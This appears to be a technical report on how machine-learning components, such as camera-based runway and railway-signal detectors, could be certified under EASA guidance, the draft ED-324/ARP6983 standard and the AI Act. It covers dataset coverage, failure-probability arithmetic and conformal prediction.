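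EASA distinguishes stability from robustness, though many researchers call both robustness. Stability concerns small disturbances, such as sensor noise, and the team must verify it over the whole ODD. Under Objective LM-13, the team must also perform "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions", including tests at the edges of the ODD, tests outside it, and adversarial tests designed to provoke an error. EASA considers formal methods promising here, but limited to local evaluations in the state of research it describes. For example, a proof might cover all slight alterations of one photograph, but not every photograph in the ODD.

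A separate objective covers the stability of the training algorithm. If replacing a few training images or changing the random starting point produces a noticeably different model, good test results from one training run are weak evidence of how the next will perform.

To implement the trained model, engineers convert it into an "inference model" that the on-board computer can run, and may simplify its arithmetic. Under Objective IMP-06, they must verify that no such change has "adversely altered the defined model properties". They then repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the inference model. Finally, they test the component on its target computer and within its subsystem, connected to representative interfaces and sensors. Existing standards cover much of the software and hardware work, but EASA says graphics processors need new guidance because their internal timing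 and interference are complex.

The W-shaped process includes a review of whether verification was complete. This replaces code coverage measurements, which are not meaningful for a neural network. As part of this review, the team must evaluate performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the runway detector has eight parameters, each divided into five ranges. There are 390,625 combinations of all eight, but only 700 combinations of two ranges from different parameters, so a team can realistically test every pair. An error that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn markings, could still go undetected.

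Many teams adapt a network that another organisation has trained on other images. EASA allows this if the applicant analyses whether the original purpose, conditions and documentation fit the new use. For models bought ready-made, it also asks the applicant to deactivate unused functions. Because a network's functions share weights, an applicant can ignore an unwanted output but cannot easily remove what the network learned in order to produce it.

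EASA acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of its objectives. Where an applicant cannot open the "black box" far enough, a separate part of the framework, called safety risk mitigation, addresses the remaining risk.

### MLEAP and the missing means of compliance

EASA commissioned a project to find out how applicants could meet the harder objectives. The project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran for two years with European research funding. The consortium consisted of the testing laboratory LNE; Airbus Protect, Airbus's safety and security consultancy; and Numalis, a French company that makes analysis tools for neural networks. According to EASA (2024), the consortium reviewed the state of the art, evaluated methods on complex aviation use cases, and proposed a generic development pipeline as a practical version of the W.

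The MLEAP project examined the representativeness of data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and training algorithms, which are the topics on which Issue 2 is least definite. EASA expected the project to refine the means of compliance for completeness, representativeness, generalisation bounds and robustness, but only the interim findings were ready in time for the paper.

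MLEAP concluded that developers must assess the completeness of a dataset case by case, because they rarely have reliable information about how often each phenomenon occurs in the ODD. The assessment requires several methods and tools and, in most cases, extensive expert work and judgement. Some tools project a dataset onto a plane to reveal empty regions, and others compare a test set with a training set. They help an expert find gaps, but they do not give the authority a threshold for how complete a dataset must be. Two applicants with similar products could both follow the recommended approach and reach different conclusions.

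Engineers also use judgement alongside probability calculations, but there they work from an agreed limit. Issue 2 supplies no comparable figure for data completeness.

EASA planned to use the final report, which appeared in 2024, in its rulemaking and in its contribution to the joint industry standard.

### From guidance to regulation

The concept papers prepare for formal rules, which EASA is developing under rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA plans to write a general framework first, with acceptable means of compliance, and then adapt the rules for each field of aviation. The list of texts to amend has 17 entries, from airworthiness and pilot licensing to drones and ground handling.

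Part of the impetus comes from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. According to the legal commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, aviation keeps its own authorities and procedures for assessing conformity.

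EASA published its first formal response, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 and could later extend to fields that Article 108 does not mention. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal prepares for requirements on AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming, and that the consultation was to last three months. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second notice, due in 2026, was to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each field.

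Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) presented it as the last concept paper in its current roadmap and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 applications and two further kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge.

A proposed change to assurance levels may matter more to manufacturers. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit", under which a system's required assurance level could fall by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide whether to allow the reduction, which would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Conventional safety assessment covers only the effects of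 a system's failure and gives no credit for accidents that the system prevents. The proposal would change this, but the applicant would need good evidence of the benefit, which is difficult to gather before the system enters service.

Neither consultation has yet produced a final text. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the NPA and Issue 3 as proposals and reported no outcome for either. The paper's list of recent publications did not include the second NPA.

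The EU has amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Neither date by itself imposes the full requirements on an aircraft maker, because in aviation they have to be introduced through the sector's own rules. The amendment also extends the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the EU's basic aviation regulation, a change the EU presents as a technical correction.

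The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", the term on which the aviation clauses depend. Under its recitals, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for automation or user assistance. Aviation safety engineers instead start from the consequences of failure. A system intended solely to automate taxiing would fulfil no safety function under the recitals, yet a hazard assessment could rate its failure catastrophic. CS 25.1309 would apply to the system however the amendment classified it.

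### The joint industry standard

A joint EUROCAE and SAE group has been drafting the industry standard for machine learning since it finished reviewing the existing standards in 2021. The standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The French aerospace industry has a strong position in the group, whose chairs are Sandrine Serres of Airbus and Fateh Kaakai of Thales, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*.

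The group presented its seventh draft at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025. According to the slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the standard covers supervised learning that ends before the product enters service, both on aircraft and in air traffic management. An applicant still carries out the usual functional hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if that assessment gives a level above DAL C. The new process applies only to the machine learning component, and existing standards still govern the rest of the system.

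The draft and Issue 2 therefore have much in common, but they differ in scope:

| | EASA Issue 2 | Joint draft, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of learning | Supervised, and unsupervised at the lowest levels | Supervised only |
| Highest level on aircraft | DAL C | DAL C |
| Highest level in air traffic management | SWAL 3 or AL 4 | SWAL 2 or AL 3 |
| Human factors | Included | Left to a separate report |
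| Information security | Included | Left to a separate report |

SWAL and AL are scales for ground software, and level 1 is the most demanding on both. In air traffic management, the industry draft goes one level higher than EASA said it would initially accept. A supplier could therefore follow the draft exactly and still have a component that Issue 2 excludes.

The two bodies also differ over graphics processors. EASA wants specific guidance because these chips can behave in ways that existing standards do not cover. The joint group treats them, along with sensors and memory, as hardware that fails at random, so engineers can use conventional failure rates. This is simpler for manufacturers, but it does not by itself address EASA's concern, because interference between tasks comes from the chip's design and can occur when nothing has broken.

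The group takes what it calls a performance-based approach to the model, in which safety is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". It regards a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Whoever sets the thresholds must therefore use the system's safety assessment to decide which error rate counts as correct.

The FAA's work on overarching properties started from the finished product and left the choice of method open, whereas EASA's objectives cover every stage of development. A joint standard recognised by both authorities could narrow this difference in practice, because a manufacturer could give both the same evidence about data and training. The manufacturer would still need to give EASA further evidence on matters the standard does not cover, including human factors and ethics.

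The drafting has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened on 1 August and accepted comments until mid-September. At that time the group aimed to publish in June 2026, after a second SAE ballot in March. EUROCAE has since moved the target date to 31 December 2026 and lists ED-324 as a draft. It plans to publish the supporting information, the worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without its examples.

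## Specifying the task and showing that the data cover it

The operational design domain (ODD) partly makes up for the missing low-level requirements. Engineers cannot define a runway in pixels, but they can specify the conditions in which the component must find one and check the labelled images against those conditions.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a camera that detects the runway during an approach. They work for SNCF, Airbus, DGA, ONERA and IRT Saint Exupéry, and they follow their own reading of the draft industry standard. Their dataset is for a neural network that draws a box around the runway. A second stage then finds the runway's corners inside the box, and a conventional geometric calculation gives the aeroplane's position from the corners.

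### From the approach path to the image

The team starts with parameters that aviation specialists already use. The distance, lateral angle and vertical angle give the aeroplane's position relative to the point where it should touch down, and roll, pitch and yaw give its orientation. The team sets a range for each parameter, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles for the distance and up to 4° to either side for the lateral angle. The region inside all six ranges is called the "generic landing approach cone".

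Some conditions are easier to state in words. The runway must be fully visible and have the standard stripes at its threshold, which specialists call the piano. The aeroplane must also be in the approach cone of only one runway, because an object detector cannot determine which of two parallel runways the crew intends to use.

The network receives pixels, so the team has to translate these conditions into properties of images. For position and tilt, the camera's geometry determines where the runway can appear in the frame and how large it looks. There is no such formula for weather, so the team might express it as ranges of contrast and brightness, and it has to justify that choice. The team also has to record dependencies between parameters. For example, Toulouse and Montreal have different weather, so the choice of airports affects how often each kind of weather should appear in the data.

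Experts then sort the contents of the image by how much they should influence detection. The runway's four-sided outline and its main markings are essential. Tyre marks or a control tower may support a detection, but the network must also work without them. The colour of the surrounding land should have no influence, so the detector must not depend on grass. The sorting changes with distance, because from several kilometres away the markings are invisible and a motorway can look much like a runway.

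Cappi and colleagues also had to adapt the ODD to their tools. Labelling large numbers of real images was too expensive, and the image generator they chose could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. This is legitimate, since under the method the team is supposed to revise the ODD as it learns what is feasible, and aeroplanes already have automatic landing systems for bad weather. But the limit came from the available software, and a manufacturer would have to decide whether a detector that works only in clear daylight is worth installing.

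### How quickly the conditions multiply

To check coverage, a team can divide each parameter into bands and count the images in each combination of bands. The divisions below are illustrative and fairly coarse.

| Parameter added | Bands | Combinations so far |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 6 | 6 |
| Lateral angle | 4 | 24 |
| Vertical angle | 4 | 96 |
| Weather (clear, haze, rain, fog, snow) | 5 | 480 |
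| Light (day, low sun, dusk, night) | 4 | 1,920 |
| Runway surface (dry, wet, snow-covered) | 3 | 5,760 |
| Roll, pitch and yaw | 4 each | 368,640 |

Ten images for each combination would come to about 3.7 million, before accounting for different airports. Some combinations are impossible, and excluding them helps a little. Ruling out dry runways in the rain, for example, removes only 384 of the 5,760 combinations in the second-to-last row. Restricting the ODD to clear daylight reduces the twenty combinations of weather and light to one, which is why such restrictions are so attractive.

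Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* that an aviation navigation database is complete if it contains, say, every runway and taxiway in France. The possible images of a railway signal are unlimited, so no dataset can contain them all, and the paper replaces strict completeness with a statistical sampling rule.

Picard and colleagues propose that a team write a specification for its dataset and a plan for verifying it, both based on a general standard. DEEL's certification workgroup has drafted such a standard, the *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). Picard and colleagues would also involve experts on the application, experts on the cameras and how they distort images, and experts on machine learning. They consider it bad practice to build a dataset from whatever images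 or recording equipment happen to be available.

### Complete data with the wrong frequencies

A dataset with no wrong labels or corrupted files can still be incomplete, for example if it has no images of fog, or unrepresentative, if it contains every condition but in the wrong proportions.

Suppose a detector fails on 1% of images in clear air, 4% in rain and 20% in fog, and 90% of real approaches are in clear air, 9% in rain and 1% in fog. The failure rate in service will be about 1.5%. A test set with equal numbers of images from each condition would give 8.3%. A set with 99% clear images, and the rest split equally between rain and fog, would give 1.1%. Both sets include all three conditions, but they give the wrong failure rate because their proportions differ from those in service.

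However, a test set of 2,000 images that copies the real proportions would contain only 20 of fog, too few to measure the failure rate in fog precisely. A better method is to collect extra images of the rare conditions, measure the failure rate in each condition separately, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. The team then needs to know those frequencies, which weather records supply for fog but probably not for worn markings or unusual reflections. Delseny and colleagues conclude that nobody can demonstrate that a dataset is representative when the true distribution is unknown. For images, they think a team can detect some unrepresentative datasets but cannot guarantee in advance that a dataset is representative.

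The definition Picard and colleagues use compares the dataset with the situations the system will actually meet, while the one Cappi and colleagues adopt requires the data to cover the full range of each parameter and match "the specified distribution". A team could satisfy the second definition even if it had specified the wrong distribution.

ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023) describes a drone-detection project whose existing images left part of the ODD uncovered and tended to show drones in certain parts of the frame. The researchers transformed the images to spread the drones evenly across the frame. This discourages the network from learning where drones usually appear, but drones may not be evenly spread in a surveillance camera's footage.

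### The LARD runway images

The runway images that Cappi and colleagues checked come from a public dataset, Landing Approach Runway Detection. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (*LARD*, 2023) created it because they knew of no open collection of images of runways seen from an approaching aeroplane. They chose positions and tilts at random around the middle of each range in the approach cone, then used Google Earth Studio to render the corresponding views from satellite imagery.

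The labels come from geometry. For each runway, a person records the latitude, longitude and altitude of the four corners once. The software knows where the virtual camera is and which way it points, so it can convert each corner into coordinates relative to the camera: *X* metres to the right, *Y* metres down and *Z* metres ahead. The corner's position in the image is then

*u* = *c*ₓ + *fX*/*Z*,  *v* = *c*ᵧ + *fY*/*Z*

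where (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ) is the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length in pixels. One set of corners therefore labels any number of images of that runway.

The formula also shows how much the task changes during an approach. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, *f* is about 887, so a runway 45 metres wide is about 7 pixels across at 6 kilometres and about 140 at 280 metres. A three-metre error in a corner's recorded position is negligible at 6 kilometres but shifts the label by nearly 10 pixels at 280 metres.

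The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports, about 450 per runway. More images per runway would have been easy to produce but nearly identical. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, as well as 103 real images. The real images are frames from landing videos on YouTube, used with permission, and people marked the runway corners by hand. The videos do not record the aeroplane's position, so nobody can assign the frames to a part of the approach cone.

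Cappi and colleagues found that the sampled positions reached all parts of the cone and that the runways had similar shapes and sizes in the training and test sets. They also found few images in which the runway looked large, which may be a weakness close to the ground. To check representativeness, they assumed that the test set reflected the ODD and compared the training set with the test set. This comparison shows that the two sets resemble each other, as expected when the same generator produced most of the images, but not that either resembles real landings.

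Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, later checked their copy of LARD for training images that should have been excluded. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or 64%, were inside the approach cone. Some of the others may be outside it because random variation around the middle of a range has no hard limits. They could not check weather or lighting, because the image records do not include them.

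Dario and colleagues published detection results, which Ducoffe and colleagues did not. They trained a small, fast network, YOLOv5-n, on images from inside the cone and tested it on the 2,212 synthetic images. They counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes shared at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict measure, 87% of the network's detections were correct and it found 78% of the runways. According to their figures, the network made an error on about 20% of the images inside the cone and 22% of those outside, so staying inside the stated ranges made little difference to this network's reliability.

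### What LARD 2.0 changed

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the dataset to correct two main weaknesses. Some of the sampled approaches were unrealistic, and the original covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial traffic.

| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the threshold |
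| Lateral angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Vertical angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
| Airports | 16 for training, 40 in the synthetic test set | 260 |
| Images | About 16,700, including 103 real | About 110,000, all rendered |
| Image generators | Google Earth Studio | Three virtual globes and two flight simulators |

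Bougacha and colleagues describe the new cone as tighter, but the lateral angle is the only angle with a narrower range. They now vary roll and yaw with distance, which the first version did not do. An aeroplane may bank steeply at 5 kilometres but not just before touchdown. They also draw the values evenly across each range, so the frequencies still do not come from real traffic, although users can supply recorded flight paths instead.

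Using several generators required a new calibration because the same coordinates can fall a few metres apart in different virtual worlds. For each generator, the researchers placed a virtual camera above every runway threshold, discarded poor images, and trained a network to find the piano markings. They then calculated the exact position of the runway corners in that generator. The labels therefore depend partly on another trained network, which a manufacturer would also have to verify.

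The new version marks runways as inside the ODD or in an "Extended ODD", where at least one parameter exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways inside the ODD and another on both groups. They scored both by average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every runway without false detections. When a detection needed 50% overlap with the runway to count, the first detector scored 0.967 inside the ODD and the second 0.870. Raising the required overlap to 75% lowered the first detector's score to 0.812.

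The second detector scored lower inside the ODD because it also reported many runways outside the ODD, which count as false detections in that score. It found 7,808 of the 8,178 runways in the extended band, compared with 4,632 for the first detector. Detecting these runways is useful if the aeroplane drifts slightly off its path, but a runway in the extended band may also be a neighbouring one where the aeroplane should not land.

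### Railway signals on film

French railway researchers have used real images. *FRSign* (Harb, Rébéna and colleagues, 2020) presents the dataset used in Pagetti's railway case, which has more than 100,000 images of six types of French signal and includes the date, time and camera settings. The researchers released about a tenth of what they had recorded by then. However, the same signal appears in many images as a train approaches it, so the dataset has far fewer independent examples than images.

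Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, covered more railway lines and weather conditions than FRSign with far fewer images. They took 3,414 frames, at least five seconds apart, from online videos of 41 French lines and labelled every visible signal by hand. But they used an existing object detector to choose the frames. Although they set it to accept even doubtful detections, signals that it missed completely could still be under-represented, and these may be the hardest to detect. The detectors they tested had an average precision of only 0.23 to 0.45, even though a predicted box needed just a 30% overlap with the labelled one to count as correct.

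### Rendered and real images

Researchers working on runway detection rely on rendered images because real ones are scarce, so they have to show that their results carry over to real images. Bougacha and colleagues provide indirect evidence by training detectors on images from each of five image generators and testing them on images from all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Detectors trained on Bing Maps or ArcGIS images transferred fairly well to each other, probably because both sources lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain. Training on all five generators gave the best average result.

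A detector that fails when the rendering software changes may well fail on a real camera too. Success with all five is more encouraging but not conclusive, because all five could lack the same feature of real images, such as dirt on the lens. Bougacha and colleagues tested only on rendered images, and Dario and colleagues left out LARD's 103 real ones. Even those 103 would give only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points in either direction for a detector that is right 80% of the time. Cappi and colleagues make the suitability of the image source a formal data requirement but leave the justification of synthetic images to future work.

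A manufacturer could still argue for partial credit if it measured the gap. Suppose a detector misses 2% of runways in rendered images and 5% in real images of the same approaches. Where real images are unavailable, the manufacturer could add three percentage points to the miss rate measured on rendered images. This assumes that the gap is no larger in those conditions, and a gap measured in sunshine is weak evidence of the gap in fog. The manufacturer would therefore need some real images from each main group of conditions, though not from every combination. LARD 2.0 could help with the comparison because its generators can replay a recorded flight path and render a counterpart to each real frame.

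### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage figures include only the listed parameters, and Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that such a list "could be infinite". Dario and colleagues showed how much an unlisted factor can matter by adding random noise to the test images, of the kind a faulty sensor might produce. They left the aeroplane's position and tilt unchanged, so a check of the six parameters of the approach cone could not have detected any difference. At the strongest noise setting, the share of images with an error rose from about 20% to 82%.

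Once engineers have thought of a factor such as sensor noise, they can add it to the ODD and collect images that show it. To find factors they have missed, they depend on reviews by specialists, trials and the study of failures. Cappi and colleagues suggest examining false detections for this purpose. If a detector mistakes a motorway for a runway, the team can list the features that distinguish the two, such as cars and a central barrier.

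Delseny and colleagues mention a method from ecology that could help a development team decide when to stop looking for new causes of failure. Ecologists plot the number of species found against the number of samples taken, and continue until the curve flattens. The team could plot causes of failure in the same way, but a curve based on a year of flights in Europe might flatten even if the data include no sandstorms.

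## Turning test results into failure probabilities

Even a perfectly representative test set gives an error rate per image, while CS 25.1309 limits failures per flight hour. To convert one into the other, engineers need to know how often the component faces a case it could get wrong. Delseny and colleagues imagine a pedestrian detector used in town. If it encounters 60 obstacles an hour and has an error rate of 10⁻³, it fails 6 × 10⁻² times per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with the same number of obstacles, it could miss only one in 60 billion.

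The result depends heavily on what engineers count as a failure. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every image the model got wrong counted as a failure, an error rate of 10⁻³ would mean 108 failures an hour, although most would be harmless in a car that detects a missed pedestrian in the next image.

Some errors are also more serious than others. Delseny and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and a false detection, which makes the car brake unnecessarily, as major. The usual loss functions penalise both equally, so a single error rate combines events with different allowed probabilities. A safety assessment therefore needs a separate rate for each type of error.

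### Bounds computed from the training data

Safety depends on the component's true risk, which is the average penalty over all the inputs it will receive, weighted by how often it will receive each one. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the true risk is the probability of an error on the next input. Nobody knows the exact distribution of those inputs, so developers can calculate only the empirical risk, which is the average penalty over the examples they have.

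On the training examples, the empirical risk is too optimistic, because training chose the parameters to make it small. Delseny and colleagues limit the gap with a simplified version of the bound that EASA gives. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true risk ≤ empirical risk + *C*₁√(*d*/*N*) + *C*₂√(log(1/*δ*)/*N*)

where *N* and *d* are again the number of training examples and the VC dimension, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. If *C*₁ is about 1, the complexity term falls below a chosen gap *g* only when *N* is at least *d*/*g*². The white paper takes a VC dimension of 10⁵ and a gap of 10⁻⁵, which gives 10⁵/10⁻¹⁰, or 10¹⁵ examples. A camera taking 30 images a second would need about a million years to collect them.

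Delseny and colleagues call this approach theoretically correct but practically intractable. They add that most older bounds do not explain why large networks work as well as they do, so a huge bound is not evidence of a bad network. Researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases.

The bound includes a complexity term because training picks the parameters after seeing the data. Among the many functions a network can represent, some will fit the examples by luck, and the bound has to account for the chance that training picked one of them. If the team freezes the model and then tests it on images not used in its development, there is only one function to judge. Each image is then like a coin toss that lands on "error" with an unknown probability *p*, and the number of parameters no longer matters.

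### What an independent test set can show

A model with error probability *p* has a probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests without an error. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the team needs enough tests to bring this probability down to 5%. That takes ln(20)/*p* tests, or about 3/*p*. Around 3,000 error-free images therefore support a claim of less than one error in 1,000. If the model makes one error, the team needs about 4.7/*p* tests to support the same claim, and if it makes two, about 6.3/*p*.

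An error-free test on 300,000 images supports a claim that *p* is below 10⁻⁵. EASA's interim method, Hoeffding's inequality, requires about 15 billion images for a gap of 10⁻⁵ between the measured and true error rates. It needs more images because it works for any measured error rate, including rates near one half, where chance has the largest effect.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. The last column below assumes a fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

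| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 1,000 years |

Counting images instead of hours does not help. At one obstacle a minute, three billion hours contain 180 billion obstacles, and the team still has to find them all. Retraining the model produces a different function, so the team strictly has to start again.

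Manufacturers don't test conventional equipment for three billion hours either. Engineers calculate its failure rate from the measured failure rates of its parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both would fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Delseny and colleagues point out that the probability given for such a rare event is partly the analyst's judgement, because nobody has observed the event often enough to measure its frequency. They recommend that any probabilistic assessment of machine learning state which meaning of probability it uses.

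The measured performance of trained components is far below what safety objectives require. Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (2022) after working through one railway and one automotive example. They also examined ways to reduce the error rate, including combining different models, letting the model decline to answer, conformal prediction, and using successive images of the same scene.

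### Several images of the same sign

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how much successive images could help. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, studies a system that warns the crew when an aeroplane taxis towards a "No Entry" sign. A missing alert is a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the parts of the system, accounts for two such signs on an average flight, and gives the trained component a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

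The component examines 12 images before it has to raise the alert, and it confirms the sign if the network has found it in at least six. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, where the failure probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses one image in ten could be part of a component that misses fewer than one sign in 10,000. For the test, Pai calculates that 26,393 independent images would keep the measured miss rate within 1.2 percentage points of the true one, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

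All this assumes that the misses are independent. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is in such strong glare that the network misses it in all 12 images. These signs raise the miss rate per image by only 0.1 percentage points, well within the test's tolerance, but by themselves they cause 10⁻³ failures per sign, five times the limit. A team could avoid the assumption by counting each approach to a sign as a single trial. The 3/*p* rule would then require 15,000 approaches without a failure, which is feasible for a minor failure condition.

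### Conformal prediction, step by step

Many networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer. Delseny and colleagues warn that it is usually wrong to read this score as a probability, since a network can give a wrong answer a high score when somebody has altered the image to cause an error. Conformal prediction sets the score aside and makes the output less precise until it contains the right answer as often as the engineer has specified. For example, a component that gave the runway's left edge as pixel 400 would instead give a range such as 388 to 412.

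French researchers mostly use the variant called split conformal prediction, which works on a finished model without retraining it:

1. The team sets aside *n* labelled examples that it did not use for training. This is the calibration set.
2. It runs the model on each one and calculates a nonconformity score, which is larger the further the model is from the truth. For the runway edge, the score could be the error in pixels.
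3. It chooses a permitted error rate *α*, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
4. For each new image, the component outputs every value whose score would be at most *q*. For the runway edge, this is the model's estimate plus or minus *q* pixels.

With 999 calibration examples and a permitted error rate of 1%, *q* is the 990th smallest score, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If that score is 12 pixels, every estimate gets a margin of 12 pixels on each side.

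The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. The new image and the 999 calibration images make 1,000 in total. If these are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely, then the new image's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It has one of the lowest 990 ranks with probability 99%, and in that case the range contains the true answer. In general,

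1 − *α* ≤ P(the output contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. Images drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee requires nothing of the network, which can be of any size and any quality. A poor network simply has larger scores, and therefore wider ranges.

The position in step 3 must not exceed *n*, or there is no score at that position. This requires at least 1/*α* − 1 calibration examples: 99 for an error rate of 1%, 999 for 0.1%, and about a billion for 10⁻⁹. With fewer examples, only a range containing every possible value can guarantee the error rate. Conformal prediction therefore needs more data as the permitted error rate falls, just as ordinary testing does.

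Conformal prediction appears to need only a third as much data, but its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate of 1%, about 37% of calibration sets would give a range with a true error rate above 1%. To be 95% sure that its own set is not one of them, the team needs 299 examples, about the number given by the 3/*p* rule. Pagetti distinguishes the two kinds of guarantee in presenting DEEL's work, and notes that a guarantee for one particular dataset takes more samples than the standard conformal one.

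### The PUNCC library

DEEL has published its conformal methods as free software. *PUNCC* (Mendil, Mossina and Vigouroux, 2023) presents a Python library written at IRT Saint Exupéry for engineers who are not specialists in these methods. The user wraps an existing model, supplies calibration data and chooses an error rate, and the library returns the model's answer along with the range or set around it. It works with models from the common machine learning packages, and users can write their own scores or ways of dividing the data.

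The 2023 version of the library had eight methods for estimating numbers and choosing between classes. According to its repository, *Puncc*, the library now has 13 and also covers object detection and anomaly detection. Some of the methods widen the range for inputs where the model tends to be less accurate. This matters for a component that is supposed to detect when its own outputs are unreliable. With a fixed margin of 12 pixels, the range is equally wide in sunshine and in fog, so the crew can't use its width to judge whether an estimate is less reliable than usual. Dario and colleagues include conformal prediction among the methods that a landing system could use in flight to discard outputs that are too uncertain.

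### Railway signals

An object detector draws a box around each object, so the range becomes a larger box that should contain the whole true box. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,395 images from 25 French railway lines, using 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The detector was DiffusionDet, the most accurate of those compared. When it found a signal, its original box contained the entire signal only 10.6% of the time. With a target of 90%, adding a fixed number of pixels to each side raised this to 92.1%, and adding a fraction of the box's size raised it to 89.4%.

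In the proportional version, the top edge moved outwards by 37% of the box's height and the other three edges by 21% or 22% of its height or width. This made the average area 2.26 times as large. A second network may still be able to use a box of that size to find the colours of the lights, but the box is more likely to include a neighbouring signal.

A box has four sides, and any of them can cut off part of the signal. The first study allowed each side a quarter of the permitted error rate, which is safe but makes the boxes larger than necessary, because the sides often fail together. In their second study, on 3,414 images, Andéol and colleagues also tried a single margin calculated from the worst of the four errors. For a target of 90%, separate margins covered 93% to 100% of the detected signals, and the single margin covered 92% to 99%, usually with smaller boxes. DiffusionDet's boxes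 grew to about 1.5 times their original width and height with the single margin in pixels, and 1.9 times with separate ones.

These figures include only the signals that the detector found. If a detector finds 80% of signals and its boxes contain 90% of those, it has correctly located 72% of all signals. The YOLOv5m detector had some of the smallest margins in the study partly because it reported few signals and located them precisely.

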